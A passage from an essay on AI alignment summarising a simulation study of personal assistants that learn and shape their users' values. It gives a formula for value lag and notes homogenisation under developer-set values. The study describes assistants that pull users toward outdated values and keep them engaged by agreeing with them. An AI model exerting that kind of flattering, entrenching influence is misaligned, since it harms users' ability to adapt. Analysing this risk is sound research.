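Personal assistants can also slow down changes that people need to make. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated 1,000 people, each with an assistant that learns its user's values and in turn influences them. Because the assistant learns from the past, it pulls its user toward the values she used to hold. Meanwhile, the values that best suit the society's conditions keep changing. If they change at a steady speed v, a person's values end up behind them by

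v(α + λ) / (λw)

where α is the strength of the assistant's influence, λ is how fast it updates its picture of the user, and w is how fast she adapts by herself. With the paper's default values of 0.1 for α, 0.1 for λ and 0.05 for w, the assistant doubles the lag she would have without it. Raising α to 0.5 makes the lag six times as long. If α stays at 0.1 and the assistant learns five times as fast, the lag is only 1.2 times as long.

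This is a version of the problem with initial reward across a whole society. In a simulation of a sudden, extreme change in conditions, people soon adapted if their assistants had little influence on them. Those whose assistants had a strong influence remained badly adapted and kept using them because the assistants still agreed with them.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that when a user's values no longer suit her conditions, her assistant should reduce its influence on her and learn faster. In their simulation, this let the user adapt. But the assistant has to identify, before the user does, which values suit the new conditions, and rapid updates could make its behavior unstable.

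The model also shows people becoming more alike. Suppose two groups live in different conditions, so that one does best with values at +1 on some scale and the other with values at −1. If everyone is strongly influenced by everyone else, both groups end up at 0, which suits neither. The average loss equals the variance of the values that would have suited them. Personal assistants don't cause this when conditions are stable, because each one eventually catches up with its user. But when Tomašev and colleagues gave all the assistants a shared set of values chosen by a developer, the shared values pulled people toward one point even without strong social influence. A developer that writes one set of rules for every user may therefore homogenize its users, even if the rules warn against it.

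Homogenizing counts as a loss in this model because the score depends on how well people's values suit their circumstances, not on how well a decision suits what they want. An agent scored this way would have no reason to make the two groups alike. Disagreement would no longer limit the score, but somebody would have to decide which values suit which circumstances, as with privileged reward. For the square, they would have to decide how much late evenings are worth to the fifth resident without relying on what she wants.
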